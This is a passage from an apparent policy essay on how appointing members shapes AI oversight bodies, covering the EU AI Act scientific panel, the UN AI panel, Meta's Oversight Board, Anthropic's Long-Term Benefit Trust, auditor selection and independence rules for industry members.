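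Pay could have a similar effect, because experts receive a fee for leading or contributing to work the AI Office requests, but not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. The fees may be too small to matter to people with other jobs.

#### Choosing three people out of sixty

Replacing a few members would hardly move the median of so large a panel. But the Commission can choose who works on a question without changing the panel. For each task, it may appoint a rapporteur (lead author) and two contributors after consulting the panel's chair. It must consider their expertise, availability and possible conflicts of interest.

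Suppose 20 of the panel's 60 members favour strict treatment of a certain kind of model. If three authors were drawn by lot, at least two would favour strict treatment about 26 percent of the time. An official who chose the three and knew everyone's views could guarantee or prevent that majority. American appeals courts use something close to a lottery to avoid this problem. The US patent office, which was free to choose its judges, for years used that freedom to get the rulings it wanted. The panel's rules of procedure could limit the three authors' influence by requiring the other members to approve their work.

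Alerts are harder to influence because they need the support of a majority of all members, which is 31 if every seat is filled. Members can prepare an alert without being asked. The rapporteur for a task needs the agreement of only a third of the members (20) to request information about a company's model.

The two thresholds affect how many members an unfriendly appointer would have to replace to block an action. If 36 members would support an alert, replacing six of them with opponents would leave 30, one short of a majority. If the same 36 would support a request for information, the appointer would have to replace 17 to bring support below 20. A body that lets a minority act is therefore harder to block through appointments.

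The Commission can stop either step without replacing any panel members. The AI Office decides whether a request for information is necessary, and it can close an alert without taking any measures. This weakens the motive for packing the panel. It also means that correctly predicting the panel's advice may not help much in predicting what happens to the company.

#### What the public can check

The Commission must publish the members' names, careers and declarations of interest, along with the panel's opinions unless they contain confidential material. The regulation does not require the Commission to publish how each member voted. The regulation also lets the panel adopt a silence procedure, under which a proposal usually passes if nobody objects by a deadline. If the panel uses one, there may be no individual votes to study.

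The European Commission lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, both nominated by the members. It called a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which people had lost control of AI models. The panel is six months old and still in its first term, so nobody can yet compare its advice under different memberships.

### The United Nations panel

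The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that more than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's 40 seats. The Secretary-General drew up a list of 40 people, and the Assembly appointed all of them on 12 February 2026. They serve in a personal capacity until February 2029.

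The United States asked for a recorded vote on the list, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The list passed with 117 countries in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States, the most powerful opponent of the appointments, did not change any of the names, which would be unusual on a body whose members a president or a company chooses.

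The Secretary-General drew up the list of members that the Assembly voted on, and so has more power over the panel's membership than any single country. A government that wants a different panel would have to influence the next list or persuade most of the Assembly to reject it. António Guterres, who chose the first members, leaves office at the end of 2026, so a successor will probably choose the next ones.

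The panel writes an annual report that summarises research on the risks and benefits of AI. It does not rule on particular models or companies, and no country has to act on the report. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, notes that the panel's members come from companies and governments as well as universities and civil society. Like the European panel, it has had only one set of members, so its work can't show what a change in membership would do.

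### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has a longer record than either panel. Meta, then called Facebook, set up the board to review its decisions about what users may post, and the board published its first rulings in January 2021. Its cases have included AI-generated images and other altered media. The board judges how Meta moderates this material but does not assess whether AI models are safe to release.

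Facebook, now Meta, chose the first co-chairs of the Oversight Board and then picked the other early members together with them. The board now selects new members itself, and the trustees who manage its money formally appoint them. The trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for how the member decided a case. Meta therefore has less control over the membership than it had at the start, though the board still depends on Meta's funding.

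In 2021 the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision in 14 of 20 cases. Critics who expected the board to side with Meta because Meta funds it would have been wrong about most of them. The figure does not measure how often Meta's moderators make mistakes, because the board chose difficult or important cases from the more than one million appeals it had received by the end of that year.

Outsiders cannot use the rulings to test the effect of individual members either. A panel, usually of five, drafts each decision, and a majority of the whole board must approve it. The board describes minority views but does not say who held them or who sat on the panel. An outsider can count how often Meta loses before and after a new member joins, but cannot tell whether that member helped draft any particular decision.

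Even the simple count would show only a very large change. With 20 rulings a year and Meta losing about 70 percent of them, that share would have to move by nearly 30 percentage points from one year to the next to be statistically significant under the usual test. The mix of cases also changes from year to year as the board picks new subjects.

Win rates also wouldn't capture some of the board's influence. In February 2024 the board agreed with Meta that an altered video of President Biden could stay on Facebook, but it called the company's policy on manipulated media incoherent and urged Meta to rewrite it. Two months later, Meta announced a new approach to labelling AI-generated content.

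### A developer's trust and outside auditors

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees elect some of the company's directors, a share that can grow to a majority. They have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, so the trust's independence depends partly on the shareholders it is meant to restrain.

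The trustees do not approve or reject individual models, and they publish no record of their votes. To predict how a new trustee would affect a decision about a model, an observer would have to guess which directors the trustee would support, how those directors would vote, and whether the company's managers would have acted differently without them. The observer could not check these guesses because no record of rulings exists.

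Outside auditors could judge particular models more directly, but someone has to choose the auditors. Two California bills from 2025 dealt with that question. SB 813, as introduced, proposed that the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and that certified developers have a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct.

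Neither bill, as introduced, proposed to assign auditors to developers. If a state only approves a list of auditors, a developer can pick the most lenient one, a weakness the Gujarat trial addressed. A state could copy part of that trial's remedy by choosing each developer's auditor at random from the approved list and paying the auditor from a common fund.

### Who should choose the members

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, sets out options for a board that would help an AI company reduce risks to society. It covers what the board should be responsible for, what legal form it should take, who should sit on it, how it should make decisions and whether they should bind the company, and what resources it needs. It does not recommend one design for every company.

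Selecting members carefully achieves little if the company can ignore them, and making their votes binding helps less if the company can replace them. Membership can matter even before a body starts its work. In 2019, Google announced an outside council on AI ethics, and employees protested against one of its members. Google dissolved the council about a week after the announcement, before it had given any advice.

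One proposed protection is to let a body choose its own members, as the Oversight Board and Anthropic's trustees largely do. Outsiders then cannot respond to an unwelcome decision by changing the membership. Members who do not need the company's approval to keep their seats should also have less reason to please it.

The voting theory described earlier suggests that on a board of nine that votes on each new member, the median member has the deciding vote. She has no reason to accept someone who would move the median away from her, so rulings should stay fairly stable while she remains. If she leaves, the other eight may split four to four over her replacement.

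A united majority could instead fill every vacancy with allies. If five like-minded members of a nine-member board did this, the board would be unanimous once the other four had left. Self-selection would then enlarge whatever advantage the first appointer gave one side. The first appointer could gain lasting influence by choosing the founding members well, but would have no later chance to correct a mistake.

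A body that controls its own membership can also come under pressure. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which elected its own members, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the company's employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him gave up their seats. The rules let the directors choose their successors, but they negotiated that choice with the people they had tried to overrule.

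#### Members with ties to industry

Critics of company-led selection worry that it can bias a review body before any case arises. A company can choose people who share its outlook, and they may suggest others like themselves. Members who hope to work for a developer later may also avoid offending it. Both kinds of bias can affect rulings without anyone giving an instruction, so banning members from taking instructions would not remove the problem.

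The usual objection to excluding industry is that the body would lose expertise. The staff of a few companies hold much of the knowledge about how the largest models are trained and tested. Reviewers without that knowledge may overlook a serious danger or demand a safeguard that does not work. They may also have to rely on the developer's own explanations, which would still give the developer influence over the review.

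The European Commission compromised on how independent members of the AI Act's scientific panel must be. According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), the draft rules would have required members to have no conflicts of interest, but the final version requires independence from companies that provide AI. While they serve, members may not work for such a company or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare other interests, including those of close relatives.

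The rule applies during the two-year term, so it does not bar someone who left a developer shortly before joining the panel or who plans to work for one afterwards. It covers the expert's own contracts but does not explicitly cover those of the expert's employer. A researcher whose institute tests models for a developer would have to declare that interest, and officials would then decide whether it was a problem.

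Industry can still contribute without voting. Companies have seats on a separate Advisory Forum, which the Commission appointed at the same time as the scientific panel. The panel can also hold a public hearing with outside groups if at least three members request it and the chair agrees. At a hearing, members can question a developer's engineers about how a model works, but the engineers have no say in whether the panel issues an alert.
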